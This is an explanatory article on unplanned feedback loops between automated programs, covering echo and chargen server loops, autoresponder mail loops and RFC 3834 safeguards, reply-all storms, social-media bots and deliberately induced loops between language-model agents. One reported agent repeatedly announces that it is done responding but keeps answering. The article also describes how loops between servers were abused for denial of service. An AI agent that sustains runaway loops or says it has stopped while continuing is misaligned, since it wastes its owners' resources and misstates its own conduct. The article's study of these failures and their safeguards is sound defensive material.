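# Unintended self-sustaining loops among bots and automated software

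## What a self-sustaining loop between programs is

Much software acts without a person approving each step. Programs answer email, tidy encyclopedia articles, adjust prices and retry failed requests. Usually a person or an outside event starts them, and they stop when the job is done. Occasionally, one program's output triggers a second program, whose output triggers the first again, and the two continue in a loop that nobody planned. A common example is two automatic out-of-office emails that keep replying to each other.

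A bot is a program that acts on a platform or network without a person approving each action. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016), a study of the programs that edit Wikipedia, describes a bot as "persistent, autonomous, and reactive". Reactivity makes loops possible. A reactive program acts in response to a trigger, such as an incoming message, a changed page or a timeout. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard, calls the trigger the "subject message" and the automatic answer the "response". A loop needs a response that another program receives and treats as a subject message.

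A self-sustaining loop is a chain of automatic events that keeps causing further events of the same kind after the first cause has gone. A program that a clock starts every minute does not qualify, however long this continues. If someone cancels one run, the next still happens, because the clock, rather than the previous run, starts it.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether the initial cause of an exchange is gone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports tests of language-model agents, which are language models run repeatedly with tools and memory so they can act. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more. Without that user the exchange would presumably have stopped, so it was not a self-sustaining loop. The researchers then created one by telling each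 agent to respond to the other's posts with its thoughts and a follow-up question. That conversation ran for at least nine days.

Viruses and worms, which Tsvetkova and colleagues list among malevolent bots, fall outside the subject, because their authors intend the copying.

### Two programs that answer each other

Suppose two programs, A and B, can each receive what the other sends. A has the rule "when x arrives, send y", and B has the rule "when y arrives, send x". A single stray x delivered to A starts a loop. A sends y, B responds with x, and that x makes A send y again.

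Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, put this formally for servers on the internet. Write A(p) for the reply that server A gives to a packet p, and B(p) for the reply that server B gives. In the simplest case A and B form a loop pair if there is some message r for which

B(A(r)) = r.

The loop may be longer, with several different messages passing between the servers before r recurs. The returning message does not have to be identical to the first, as long as it triggers the same reaction. For example, two replies from the internet's address directory may contain different addresses and still trigger the same reaction from the server that receives them.

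A loop can meet this condition without any program making an error. The clearest example involves the echo service, a debugging tool. Postel's *Echo Protocol* specifies that the service "simply sends back to the originating source any data it receives". One version uses datagrams, self-contained packets that need no standing connection, and answers each datagram with one datagram. When an engineer sends a test packet, the server returns it and the exchange ends, because the engineer's program does not send it back again. But if a packet reaches one echo server with a second echo server's address as its origin, the two servers return it to each other indefinitely, even though both are following the standard.

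To check that this happens on real machines, Pan and colleagues connected 1,000 random pairs of echo servers through a proxy that cut off any exchange after about 25 packets, and 83.8% of the pairs looped. The test measured how many pairs could loop, but Rossow knew of no case in which anyone had exploited such loops in the field, according to *Loop DoS* (2024), an announcement from CISPA, the German security institute where the three work.

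Faulty programs can also form loops. The standard for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, forbids answering an error message, yet Pan and colleagues found thousands of servers that answer one error message with another. A loop alone therefore does not show whether either program is faulty. To determine that, one has to examine the rules each program follows and what connects them.

### The reproduction number

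Whether a loop dies out, persists or grows depends mostly on its reproduction number, R, which is the mean number of further automatic events that one event in the loop directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections.

Suppose R is below 1. One starting event causes R further events on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The total, counting the first event, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

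The average burst is 10 events long at R = 0.9 and 100 events long at R = 0.99. When R is close to 1, a change of settings that raises it only slightly can therefore make the average burst ten times as long.

Bursts also vary widely in size around the average. Suppose the number of events each event causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. At R = 0.9, about 41% of starting events then cause nothing, while between 1% and 2% set off more than 100 events. An operator could see dozens of harmless starts and then a long burst from the same programs, even though nothing had changed.

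When R is above 1, the number of events grows exponentially. With R = 2 and a cycle of ten seconds, one event becomes two after ten seconds and four after twenty. After 200 seconds, the twentieth round contains 2²⁰ events, about a million. Moore uses the name "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for the email version, in which one message causes several and each of those triggers the same bug again. In their scans, Pan and colleagues found servers that could contribute to this kind of growth because they sent more than one reply to a single packet, usually between two and nine and in a few cases hundreds. Even with R = 2, about a fifth of all chains die out early by chance, under the same Poisson assumption.

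When the number of events each event causes is 1, whether the loop lasts forever depends on whether that number is fixed or an average. Two echo servers on a perfect line send exactly one reply to each message, so the exchange never ends. If the number varies with a mean of 1, the chain is certain to die out eventually, because the count of live events fluctuates and the chain cannot restart once that count reaches zero. Under the Poisson assumption, only about 2% of such chains last beyond a hundred rounds.

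Real networks lose some messages. If the network between two echo servers loses one datagram in a thousand and nothing replaces it, R is 0.999 and an exchange lasts a thousand messages on average. In practice, an exchange said to run "for ever" lasts until the first lost message, which may be a long time on a good network.

R is a property of the combination of programs, not of either one alone. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), Chugh, Singh and colleagues had language-model agents arrange a meeting between one professor and one student, which should take only a few messages. When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, they averaged 162 messages per run over ten runs, largely because they kept exchanging pleasantries and acknowledgements after booking the meeting. When one of the two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 instead, the average fell to 19. The number of messages varied widely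 between runs in both set-ups, but the difference in averages is large enough to take seriously.

The false alarm in *Agents of Chaos* also makes sense in these terms. If R is 0.9, a person who writes one message in ten can keep an exchange going indefinitely. An observer who only counts messages will see a steady flow and mistake it for a loop with R = 1. The observer can tell the difference by having the person stop writing and waiting to see whether the exchange dies out.

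### Delay and saturation

Delay is the time between an event and the further events it causes. For a given R, it affects how fast the loop runs but not how many events occur in each round. At one doubling per round, twenty doublings take 200 seconds if each round lasts ten seconds, and twenty days if each lasts a day.

These loops vary widely in speed. Two echo servers can exchange many messages in a second. Among Wikipedia's bots, Tsvetkova and colleagues found that successive reverts (edits that restore an earlier version of a page) were typically about a month apart. They attribute this to bots working through articles in order and to a policy that requires bots to wait between edits. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) disputes how much of that reverting was conflict, but its objection does not concern the timing.

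Slow loops are easy to miss. The nine-day relay in *Agents of Chaos* used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That is under 7,000 a day, which few owners would notice on a bill. Fast loops can grow very large before anyone can respond. In the doubling example, if a person gets an alert after three minutes, the loop is already producing hundreds of thousands of events per round.

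Exponential growth cannot last. Ten more doublings would take the loop from a million events in round twenty to a billion per round, but it would run out of network capacity, processor time, disk space or money well before that. At this point, called saturation, the supply of some resource, and no longer R, sets the rate of events. Messages get lost or wait in queues, and each event causes on average one further event or fewer. The loop may then collapse, or it may keep running at the maximum rate and crowd out useful work. Engineers call an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has ended a metastable failure.

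Loops in language-model agents are often limited by money. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of agent projects for circular paths with no effective limit and confirmed 68. They judged that 65 could run up charges for model calls. In 19 cases, the text that the agent carries from step to step could also grow longer than the model can read at once.

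### Forms that a loop can take

In the simplest form, each message gets one reply, and the rate stays roughly constant. The echo servers do this, and so did the two agents that asked follow-up questions.

In an oscillation, a shared object goes back and forth between states. One program sets a page to version 1, another restores version 2, and the first sets version 1 again. The events may be as regular as in a steady exchange, but they undo one another. Runaway growth occurs when R is above 1, and it lasts until saturation.

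In a livelock, programs are constantly active but make no progress, unlike in the better-known deadlock, where each program is stuck waiting for another. A monitor that checks whether programs are busy will catch a deadlock but miss a livelock.

Chugh and colleagues saw livelocks when a professor's agent tried to schedule one meeting for several teaching assistants. In some runs, the agents kept exchanging messages and never agreed on a time. An example drawn from their group-chat tests shows how delay can cause this. Alice's agent proposes Tuesday. Bob's agent accepts, and Cara's asks for Wednesday. Bob's agent adapts to Cara's request, so Alice's agent concludes that everyone prefers Wednesday and switches, just as a message arrives from Cara's agent withdrawing its request. Each agent starts composing before it has seen the latest message, so it reacts to a situation that no longer holds.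 A similar problem occurs when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside in the same direction.

These labels overlap. Whether a loop is a livelock depends on what the programs were meant to do, so an oscillation is also a livelock if they were meant to settle on something. The long exchanges of thanks between the professor's and the student's agents were wasteful, but hardly a livelock in the strict sense, because the meeting was already in the calendar.

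### Brakes

A brake is any rule or limit that stops or slows a loop. The simplest is a counter. *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6-based Residential Broadband Networks* (2020) describes two routers in a provider's network. Router A has a fixed instruction to pass a block of addresses to router B. Router B has instructions for each customer's addresses and passes everything else to A, so a packet for an unused address in the block goes back and forth between them. Every packet carries a hop limit of at most 255, and each router lowers it by one. A packet can cross more than a hundred times in each direction before the limit reaches zero and a router discards it.

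An autoresponder can also stop a loop by keeping a record of its past replies. Moore recommends sending an absence notice to the same sender no more than once in seven days. Two autoresponders that follow this rule send each other one notice and then stop. He also recommends that automatic messages carry a mark and that autoresponders not reply to marked messages, which reduces R for that path to zero.

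Rate limits are less dependable because their effect depends on what happens to events above the limit. A server that drops messages above its limit can end a one-for-one exchange immediately, and Pan and colleagues think this stopped some of their test loops. A limit that only postpones events lengthens the delay but does not change R. Wikipedia's usual ten-second gap between bot edits is a limit of this kind, and two bots that obey it can keep reverting each other for years.

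A limit also has to apply to the path that the loop takes. The hop limit that stops the loop between the two routers doesn't stop one between two echo servers, because each reply is a new packet with a fresh count. Hou and colleagues make the same point about language-model agents, which normally repeat a cycle of calling a model, using a tool and reading the result. The usual toolkits for building agents offer limits on the number of steps, but developers sometimes leave the limit out, set it badly or attach it to the wrong part of the program. In other cases, the loop ends only when the model's output contains no tool call, and nothing guarantees that this will happen.

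The 68 unbounded loops were in 47 of the 6,549 projects that Hou and colleagues examined, or about 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, since comparison with other methods turned up seven cases that their tool had missed. But they found these loops by reading code, and most may never have run out of control in use.

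## Automatic replies that set off more automatic replies

An email carries two sets of addresses. The header contains the From, To and Reply-To lines that a mail program displays. The envelope contains the addresses that mail servers use for delivery, and loops between automatic replies depend on these. One of them is the envelope sender, where a server sends a failure notice, or bounce, if it cannot deliver the message. On delivery, the receiving server copies the envelope sender into a header line named Return-Path. In RFC 3834, the proposed standard on automatic replies, Moore recommends sending absence notices only to that address, because it is the only one in the message that a programmer can expect to be suitable for a reply the sender did not anticipate.

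### One message and two autoresponders

Suppose Anna writes to Ben on a Friday afternoon, switches on her autoresponder and leaves. Ben is already away.

1. Anna's message reaches Ben's mailbox with Anna's address as the envelope sender.
2. Ben's autoresponder sends an absence notice to Anna's address. It gives Ben's address as the envelope sender, as an ordinary mail program would.
3. The notice reaches Anna's mailbox. Her autoresponder treats it as a new message from Ben and sends him her own notice.
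4. Ben's autoresponder receives that notice and handles it as in step 2.

Anna's original message has no effect after step 2. Each notice causes exactly one more, so R is 1, and the exchange continues as fast as the mail servers allow.

Bounce messages can loop in the same way. If a server cannot deliver a message, it sends a notice to the envelope sender. If that address doesn't work either, a second server may send a notice about the notice. A posting to an internet standards mailing list, *rfc 1123 issue*, warns that such messages can grow with every round and use up network capacity and disk space. If each notice contains the previous one and adds two kilobytes, the thousandth is two megabytes long, and the thousand together total about a gigabyte.

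Benjamin Young described a loop like Anna and Ben's in 2002 on the mailing list for Exim, a mail server program. His address had an autoresponder, and whenever he wrote to an address that also had one, such as a system that opens support tickets automatically, the two answered each other. He usually received about 300 tickets or other automatic replies in ten minutes, or one every two seconds. Each exchange continued until he blocked the other address. Woodhouse, in *Cascading Autoresponder Loops*, told him to check his own autoresponder first and, if it was working correctly, to find out what was wrong with the other one.

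In a comment on *Out-of-Office Replies are Evil*, an article on the computer-advice site Ask Leo!, a reader describes a colleague who came home after a weekend to more than 30,000 emails because she and one of her correspondents had both left autoresponders on. The story is second-hand, but it is plausible because the rate, about one message every six seconds over two days, is slower than in Young's loop.

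### How a mailing list multiplies replies

A mailing list sends each message it receives to every subscriber. If an autoresponder replies to the list instead of to the message's author, its reply reaches every other autoresponder on the list.

Suppose three faulty autoresponders subscribe to a list, and each ignores only its own messages. Someone posts a question, and all three reply to the list. Each reply triggers one reply from each of the two autoresponders that did not write it, so R is 2 and the next three rounds bring 6, 12 and 24 messages. After ten rounds the list has carried 3,069 automatic messages. If it has 1,000 subscribers, the server has made about three million deliveries.

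With n such autoresponders, R is n − 1, and round k brings

n(n − 1)^(k−1)

messages. One autoresponder alone sends a single reply and stops. Two keep up a steady exchange of two messages per round, and a third makes the number double every round. A list could therefore work well for years and then flood in the first week of the summer holidays, although nobody had changed the list or any of the programs.

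According to Ask Leo!, an autoresponder should answer each sender only once and never answer a mailing list. A flood can happen only if autoresponders break both rules. Suppose the three programs above still reply to the list but answer each author only once. They send 3 messages in the first round and 6 in the second. By then each program has answered the person who posted the question and both of the other programs, so the exchange ends after 9 messages.

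A forwarding rule can keep a loop going just as a mailing list can. Another reader of Ask Leo! describes a lead engineer whose mail program forwarded messages with certain words in the subject line to the whole engineering staff. One recipient was away and had an autoresponder on. The absence notice went back to the lead engineer, presumably with the same words in its subject line, and the rule forwarded it to the whole staff, which triggered another notice. Only one notice circulated at a time, but each round put a new copy in every engineer's mailbox, and eventually the mail server went down. Moore recommends repeating the original subject line in a reply, which can set off a forwarding rule like this one. But he also recommends keeping a record of past replies, which would have stopped the autoresponder after one notice to the lead engineer.

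### Reply-all storms

Reply-all storms can load a mail system just as heavily, but people write most of the messages. A storm ends when they stop writing, so it is not strictly a self-sustaining loop.

The best-known case happened at Microsoft in 1997. Larry Osterman explains in *Me Too!* (2004), a Microsoft blog post, that a developer had created several distribution lists, each containing about a quarter of the company's mailboxes. One employee noticed being on a list called Bedlam DL3 and wrote to the whole list asking to be removed. Other members replied to everyone with "Me too!", and others replied to everyone asking people to stop doing so. In *I survived Bedlam3*, a first-hand account, Bliss (2013) recalls that the version of Microsoft's Exchange mail server then in use had no way to stop such a storm of replies.

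Osterman estimates the traffic at about 15.6 million messages in roughly an hour. He assumes that 1,000 of 13,000 members replied, which gives 13 million deliveries, and that 200 of those who replied had requested automatic receipts, which adds 2.6 million. Elsewhere in the same post he gives the size of the list as 25,000, which would nearly double the total. The receipts added to the load but could not prolong the storm, because a receipt goes only to the person who requested it and normally triggers no further messages.

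A storm can grow even when almost everybody on the list behaves sensibly. On a list of 13,000, R (the average number of new messages that each message triggers) reaches 1 as soon as one reader in 13,000 answers each message with another message to everyone. R falls later because people realise what is happening and most of them reply only once.

A fault in Exchange also created a loop that needed no human action. The program that moved mail between servers crashed when a message had more than 8,000 recipients, but only after sending up to 8,000 copies. When it restarted, it found the message still in its queue, sent copies to the same 8,000 people and crashed again. This was an extreme case of the automatic retries that can keep an overloaded service down. Shutting the program down only postponed the problem, because the messages stayed in the queue. Engineers had to repair the program and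 clear the queues, and the mail system took about two days to recover.

Microsoft then added a per-message recipient limit to Exchange, but the limit helps only if an administrator sets it low enough. Osterman expected it to prevent a repeat. In January 2019, another reply-all thread drew in thousands of Microsoft employees, according to CBS News' *More than 11,000 at Microsoft said to be ensnared in "reply all"*.

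An even larger storm hit the mail system of the National Health Service in England on 14 November 2016. An IT consultant in Croydon wrote to what she thought was a group of fewer than 20 people, but the message went to about 840,000 accounts. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017), citing a report by NHS Digital, which manages the system, gives a total of 500 million emails in 75 minutes. About 600 messages to every account would produce that total. If each came from a different person, fewer than one account holder in a thousand took part. That day, a spokesperson blamed a user who had set up the list wrongly, according to Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors. In its later report, NHS Digital blamed a software configuration error.

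### The brakes in RFC 3834

Autoresponders can go wrong in several ways, and RFC 3834 has a brake for each of the main ones.

One way to prevent a loop is for an autoresponder to leave the envelope sender field of its reply empty, which is written as a pair of angle brackets with nothing between them. A program that receives the reply then has no address to answer, and a server that fails to deliver it has nowhere to send a bounce. Mail servers used this method for bounces long before RFC 3834. Sendmail's *MAIL FROM:&lt;&gt;* quotes an early mail standard under which servers should not send notices about problems with notices and can use the empty address to prevent loops. According to *rfc 1123 issue*, an undeliverable message with an empty return address should go to the local postmaster, the person who looks after the mail server.

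If the address is empty, whoever runs the autoresponder never learns that a reply has bounced, so a company that wants to know when its support tickets fail to arrive will want a working address there. The Auto-Submitted header can stop a loop in this case. Moore specifies the value "auto-replied" for answers to other messages and "auto-generated" for messages from scheduled jobs. An autoresponder should not answer a message in which this header has any value other than "no". This addresses the mistake in step 3 of the example, where Anna's autoresponder treated a notice from Ben's program as a message from Ben. Moore also suggests starting the subject line with "Auto:", but only to help human readers, and advises programmers not to rely on it.

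If the other program neither marks its messages nor checks for marks, an autoresponder can still stop the loop by keeping a record of recent correspondents. The record only has to outlast one round trip, which is far shorter than the recommended seven days. Once the autoresponder withholds a reply, no message remains to restart the exchange when the record expires. In Young's case, a record of one minute would probably have been enough. Some readers of Ask Leo! prefer one notice a day to one per absence because correspondents forget. A daily notice prevents loops just as well.

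Moore recommends the record for absence notices but not for services such as ticket systems, where users expect an answer to every request. The record fails if the other program writes from a new address each time, as a ticket system might do by creating a separate address for every ticket.

Other rules in the standard deal with mailing lists. An autoresponder should send an absence notice only if one of its owner's addresses appears in a recipient line such as To or Cc. A message that comes through a list usually has the list's address there instead, so the autoresponder sends nothing. It should also ignore the Reply-To line when addressing the notice, because the author may have set it to direct human replies to the whole list. Finally, each automatic reply should have only one recipient, which keeps the number of new messages per reply low unless that recipient is a list.

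### Why a brake depends on the other program

The empty return address and the Auto-Submitted header have no effect unless the receiving program checks for them. Woodhouse told Young that the other autoresponder could be at fault for answering error messages, for sending its own replies without the empty return address that marks an error message, or for both.

These possibilities determine which pairs of programs would loop. The table assumes that neither program keeps a record of correspondents and that both use the same kind of mark.

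| | Correct | Sends unmarked replies | Answers marked mail | Has both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | stops | stops | stops | loops |
| **Sends unmarked replies** | stops | loops | stops | loops |
| **Answers marked mail** | stops | stops | loops | loops |
| **Has both faults** | loops | loops | loops | loops |

A correct autoresponder can thus end up in a loop, but only with a program that has both faults. If Young's autoresponder was working correctly, the ticket system must have had both. The table also shows why a single fault can go unnoticed for a long time. A program that sends unmarked replies, for example, causes no loop until it exchanges messages with another program that does the same.

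In practice, programs often use different marks. When a contributor to the Exim list claimed that all automatic mail should have an empty return address, Ramasubramanian (2001) replied in *RFC 2821 and "headers_sender_verify"/"headers_checks_fail"* that autoresponders do not always send one, and pointed to the X-Loop header as another mark. A program adds this header to each message it handles and refuses any message that comes back with it. This works well when two accounts forward mail to each other, because forwarding normally preserves the header. But an autoresponder writes a new message and usually copies few of the old header lines, so the mark is lost and the loop continues. The hop limit fails between two echo servers for the same reason.

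Automatic messages can also lose their identifying marks in transit. A server that forwards a message may replace the empty return address with its own, which makes the message look like ordinary mail to the next autoresponder. Some autoresponders that find no return address have guessed one from other header lines. Moore advises against this, noting that such guesses have caused problems.

The wording of the standard is another weak point. Internet standards use MUST for an obligation, SHOULD for a strong recommendation and MAY for an option. RFC 3834 says that autoresponders MUST NOT answer a message with an empty return address, but only that they MAY put an empty return address on their own replies. In January 2004, while the document was still a draft, Woodhouse argued in *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops* that this MAY should have been a MUST. He had expected pressure from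 users of faulty mail programs to weaken it to a SHOULD, and was amazed to find a MAY, which the published version kept.

Woodhouse's objection seems right. If every autoresponder sent the same mark, two of them could loop only if both answered marked mail. But stricter wording affects only programmers who follow the standard, and Woodhouse thought that many faulty autoresponders were already in use.

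### The TFTP bug

Loops between network servers work much like loops between autoresponders but can run much faster. An early example is a bug in TFTP, a file-transfer protocol, that engineers called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome". It is milder than the exponential growth that Moore describes under a similar name.

TFTP sends a file in numbered blocks. The sender transmits one block and waits for an acknowledgement before transmitting the next. Under the original rules, either side could resend its latest packet when it received a duplicate of an old one. RFC 1123, a standard for internet hosts whose text appears in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome*, explains how this goes wrong. The following steps use block 5 as an example.

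1. The sender transmits block 5. The receiver acknowledges it, but the network delays the acknowledgement.
2. The sender's timer runs out, and it transmits block 5 again. The receiver acknowledges the second copy too.
3. The delayed acknowledgement arrives, and the sender transmits block 6.
4. The other acknowledgement of block 5 arrives, and the sender transmits block 6 again.
5. The receiver acknowledges both copies of block 6, so the sender transmits block 7 twice, and the same happens with every later block.

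One late packet has doubled all the traffic that follows. Each packet still causes only one further packet, so R is 1, but two chains of packets are now running where there should be one. The duplication ends when the transfer does or when the network loses one of the extra packets. If the transfer completes, the file arrives intact, so a user may notice nothing except a slow transfer. But packets are often late because of congestion, and the extra packets add to it, which may delay more packets.

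To prevent the loop, the sender must never retransmit a block in response to a duplicate acknowledgement. It still retransmits when its timer runs out, so packets that really are lost get sent again. Unlike a mark on an email, this fix works even if only one side has it. The 1992 revision of the standard, IETF's *The TFTP Protocol (Revision 2)*, corrected the bug, but programmers kept repeating it. Garrod (2011), in *potential TFTP bug*, found it in what was then the latest version of curl, a widely used file-transfer program. He doubted that the standard fix alone would be enough there, because curl by default waited 15 seconds before retransmitting. A bug report to Apache, which publishes open-source software, describes the same mistake in its TFTP client.

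### Servers that answer everything

Chargen, short for character generator, is an old testing service that answers any datagram with a string of arbitrary characters. If it exchanges packets with an echo server, every packet from one triggers a packet from the other, because neither service is designed to recognize a message that needs no answer.

In February 1996, *UDP Port Denial-of-Service Attack*, an advisory from CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that attackers were deliberately setting off such exchanges between echo and chargen services, creating a loop the services' designers had not planned. The traffic could make both machines unusable and congest the network between them for everyone else. CERT advised administrators to turn off both services, which it believed hardly anyone needed, and to block them at the firewall. When Pan and colleagues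 scanned the internet in January 2024, 52,707 echo servers and 22,576 chargen servers still answered.

Pan and colleagues studied six old protocols of this kind and three in everyday use: TFTP, which transfers files, DNS, the internet's address directory, and NTP, which synchronises clocks. These three distinguish requests from replies and error messages, and servers should not answer error messages. The researchers wanted to know how many servers answer them anyway.

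There were too many servers, millions of them, to test every pair, so the researchers sent each server a small set of messages, many of which should get no answer, and grouped the answers by meaning. They then sent samples from each group to all the servers and recorded which kind of answer came back. They drew the results as a graph in which each point is a kind of message and each arrow stands for the servers that answer one kind with another. A closed path in the graph indicates servers that might answer each other endlessly. To check, they took 100 pairs of servers from each closed path and relayed packets between the two servers in each pair, using the same kind of proxy as in the echo test, at no more than three packets per second for each server.

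| Protocol | Servers that might loop | Tested pairs that looped | Estimated exposed servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 140,334 | 70.1% | 98,374 |
| NTP | 86,469 | 95.2% | 82,318 |
| TFTP | 22,518 | 84.5% | 19,027 |
| Six old protocols | 123,626 | 78.1% | about 96,500 |

Each estimate in the last column is the number of servers multiplied by the success rate of the pairs. The estimates add up to the study's headline figure of about 296,000 exposed hosts, which CISPA rounds to 300,000. This total is not a count of servers that the researchers saw looping. It may be somewhat low, since a pair fails if either server has gone offline. If servers drop out independently, a 70% success rate for pairs means that about 84% of individual servers still work. The study also covered only the older and more common IPv4 addresses and left out rare kinds of answer.

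The DNS figures call for more caution. About 98,700 of the 140,334 addresses appeared in loops that seem to involve censorship equipment, which injects false answers when it detects a blocked name. About 90% of these addresses were in Iran. The equipment tends to sit at a country's network border, so two addresses inside Iran may not loop even though the graph suggests they would. Pan and colleagues acknowledge they may have overestimated the number of looping pairs.

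Every NTP and TFTP loop the researchers found consisted of error messages sent in reply to other error messages. Some of the NTP loops probably come from old copies of ntpd, a popular time server, whose developers fixed a fault of this kind after it was made public in 2009. Others involve products that are no longer sold or maintained and may never be fixed.

A rule against answering errors also fails if a server cannot recognise the error. Pan and colleagues got a DNS server and a TFTP server to loop on their own machines. The DNS server treated a TFTP error message as a malformed DNS message and returned a DNS error. The TFTP server could not interpret that error and returned another of its own. A server can avoid this by not replying to malformed messages, but this makes honest mistakes harder to debug. It can also check a packet's source port. Clients normally send from temporary ports,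 whereas both servers in these loops send from fixed server ports. Rejecting packets from those ports can break the loop without the other server's cooperation, but it may also block some time servers and older DNS servers that send legitimate requests from fixed ports.

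## Social-media bots and language-model agents that keep each other talking

An email autoresponder answers almost everything it receives. Most social-media bots are more selective, so two of them start a conversation only if each posts something the other is set to answer. Language-model agents can answer almost any message, which makes a conversation easier to start. They can also end one without a stopping rule, though not reliably.

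### Keyword and mention triggers

A bot with a keyword trigger searches new posts for certain words and replies to any that contain them. A bot with a mention trigger replies to any post that contains its account name after an @ sign. On Twitter (now X), a reply carries the name of the account it answers, so one stray post is enough to start a loop between two bots that both answer mentions.

BankFan, a joke program that replied to tweets about Bank of America, might have set off a loop with the bank's own help account. According to npm's *bank fan*, its entry in a public library of JavaScript code, the program used a list of words to tell praise from complaints. It answered complaints with "maybe @BofA_Help has some input here?", which mentions the help account. That account had stock answers, and one quoted in Consumerist's *Proof That Bank Of America's Twitter Account Is Moderated By Robots*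 (2013) began "I work for Bank of America." If the help account answered mentions automatically, the bank's name in its answer could trigger BankFan again. This is inferred from the wording of the replies, not from a recorded exchange. BankFan's developer expected Twitter to suspend any account running the program every few hours.

Bank of America's help account may not have been a bot. In July 2013, an activist from the Occupy movement tweeted that police had chased him away from the bank's headquarters. The help account then wrote to many of the people who commented, repeatedly offering to review their accounts, although they had said nothing about having one. Consumerist took this as proof of automation. According to Digiday, the bank denied that a bot had replied, and Digital Strategy Consulting's *Twitter fail* (2013) attributes the replies to employees working from an inflexible script.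 Bambrough, in *not a bot at bofa just what social banking looks like*, thought a human was more likely but that we would probably never know. An employee with a script follows much the same rule as a bot, but can notice that a conversation is going nowhere.

The same doubt applies to a conversation involving Olivia Taters, a Twitter bot that sounded like a teenage girl. Its creator, Dubbin, programmed it to find tweets containing adverbs such as "literally" and replace the words after the adverb with a line from another tweet. According to International Business Times' *Twitter Suspends Beloved Teenage Bot 'Olivia'*, it also answered its followers and sometimes connected with other bots. One summer it was exchanging tweets with a bot that imitated the film producer Keith Calder when an account representing Bank of America joined in. The article calls that account a bot too, but it could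 have been an employee with a script. Even if all three were automated, it would still be unclear whether each tweet triggered the next, and for how long.

Most of the evidence for loops between social-media bots is anecdotal. People passed the stories on because they were funny, and few include logs or counts. The stories make it plausible that such loops happen, but they can't show how often they happen or how long they typically last.

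### Platform limits on messages between bots

Unlike email, a chat platform delivers every message itself and has a record of which accounts are registered as bots, so it can block messages from one bot to another. This reduces R to zero on every path between registered bots, however badly their developers wrote them. The messaging service Telegram does this by default.

The same rule also blocks useful messages. Dashecorp, a small team with three agents on separate channels, had to pass requests between them through a human. The team then moved the agents to a shared Discord server and wrote its own rules to prevent infinite loops. Telegram relaxed its default in May 2026, according to The Tech Outlook (2026). Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* presents the change as a way to automate work with "fully autonomous agents".

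Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* sets out the current rules, which depend on a setting that developers can switch on for each bot.

| Where the bots meet | Which bots need the setting | Which messages get through |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | At least one of the two | Commands addressed to the receiving bot, and direct replies to its messages |
| Group chat, if the receiving bot may read all messages | The receiving bot | Ordinary messages from other bots as well |
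| Private chat | Both | Messages that one bot sends to the other |
| Chat that a bot handles through a user's business account | The sending bot | Messages to other bots in that chat |

These conditions make it harder to start a loop by accident, but they don't stop one that has started. If each bot answers with a direct reply, each reply meets the condition for delivering the next. Only one of the two bots in a group needs the setting, so a bot can receive messages from another bot even if its developer never planned for that.

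Telegram warns that the feature "can create infinite reply loops" and tells developers to make sure exchanges end. It recommends that a bot ignore repeated messages, limit how much it sends in each chat, and set a timeout and a maximum interaction depth for each pair of accounts. The maximum depth is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it ends an exchange whatever the messages contain. Ignoring repeated messages works against a bot with a few stock answers but does little against one that words every reply differently.

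Twitter suspended the bot account Olivia Taters. International Business Times thought the most likely reason was that Twitter had changed its programming interface to fight spam bots. Suspending an account ends any loop it is in, but also removes bots that were doing no harm.

### What changes when a language model writes the replies

A keyword bot stops replying when a message lacks its keyword, but a language-model agent will normally respond to any message its software prompts it to answer, whether that message is a question, a thank-you or a goodbye. The wording also changes from one message to the next, so a filter that looks for identical text will miss the repetition.

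On the other hand, the model may leave a message unanswered, and it takes only one of the two agents to do so. Suppose that agents A and B each answer 99% of the messages they receive. An exchange between them then lasts 100 messages on average. Now replace B with an agent that answers only 80%. If p and q are the two agents' chances of answering and the agent with chance p writes first, the average number of messages is

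(1 + q)/(1 − pq),

which falls to about nine. Chugh and colleagues measured a drop of this kind in their meeting-scheduling tests when they changed the model behind just one of the two agents. Real agents don't have a fixed chance of answering, of course. A message that ends with a question is more likely to get an answer than one that ends with thanks.

An agent can stop a conversation only if it has a way to send nothing. *Agents of Chaos* describes how a researcher pressed an agent called Ash to leave a Discord server. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Between two agents, such an announcement could prolong the conversation, because the other agent can answer it.

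The software can give an agent a way to stay silent. OpenClaw, the program that ran Ash, already does this for its regular check-ins. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed code, which OpenClaw discards instead of posting.

Safeguards for email autoresponders are also useful for agents. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered. They first had it devise its own way of keeping track, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Moore's advice that autoresponders keep a record of past replies is much the same.

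### The looping tests in *Agents of Chaos*

The tests used two agents, Ash and Flux. Both had the same owner and ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a model to chat services, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, where it could execute commands and rewrite its own instructions. People and agents communicated on Discord.

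OpenClaw can start an agent without a new message. A "heartbeat" runs every 30 minutes by default and has the agent go through a checklist, while a "cron job" runs a task at a set time. *Agents of Chaos* reports that both were unreliable early in the study and that people started most of what the agents did. Even when told to work autonomously, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. Agents like these seem unlikely to keep a long loop going, and the apparent loop that prompted the tests did depend on a user who was prompting the agents every few messages.

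That user was involved only in the earlier, accidental episode. The researchers later tried four times to create a loop on purpose, each time through requests on Discord from someone other than the agents' owner.

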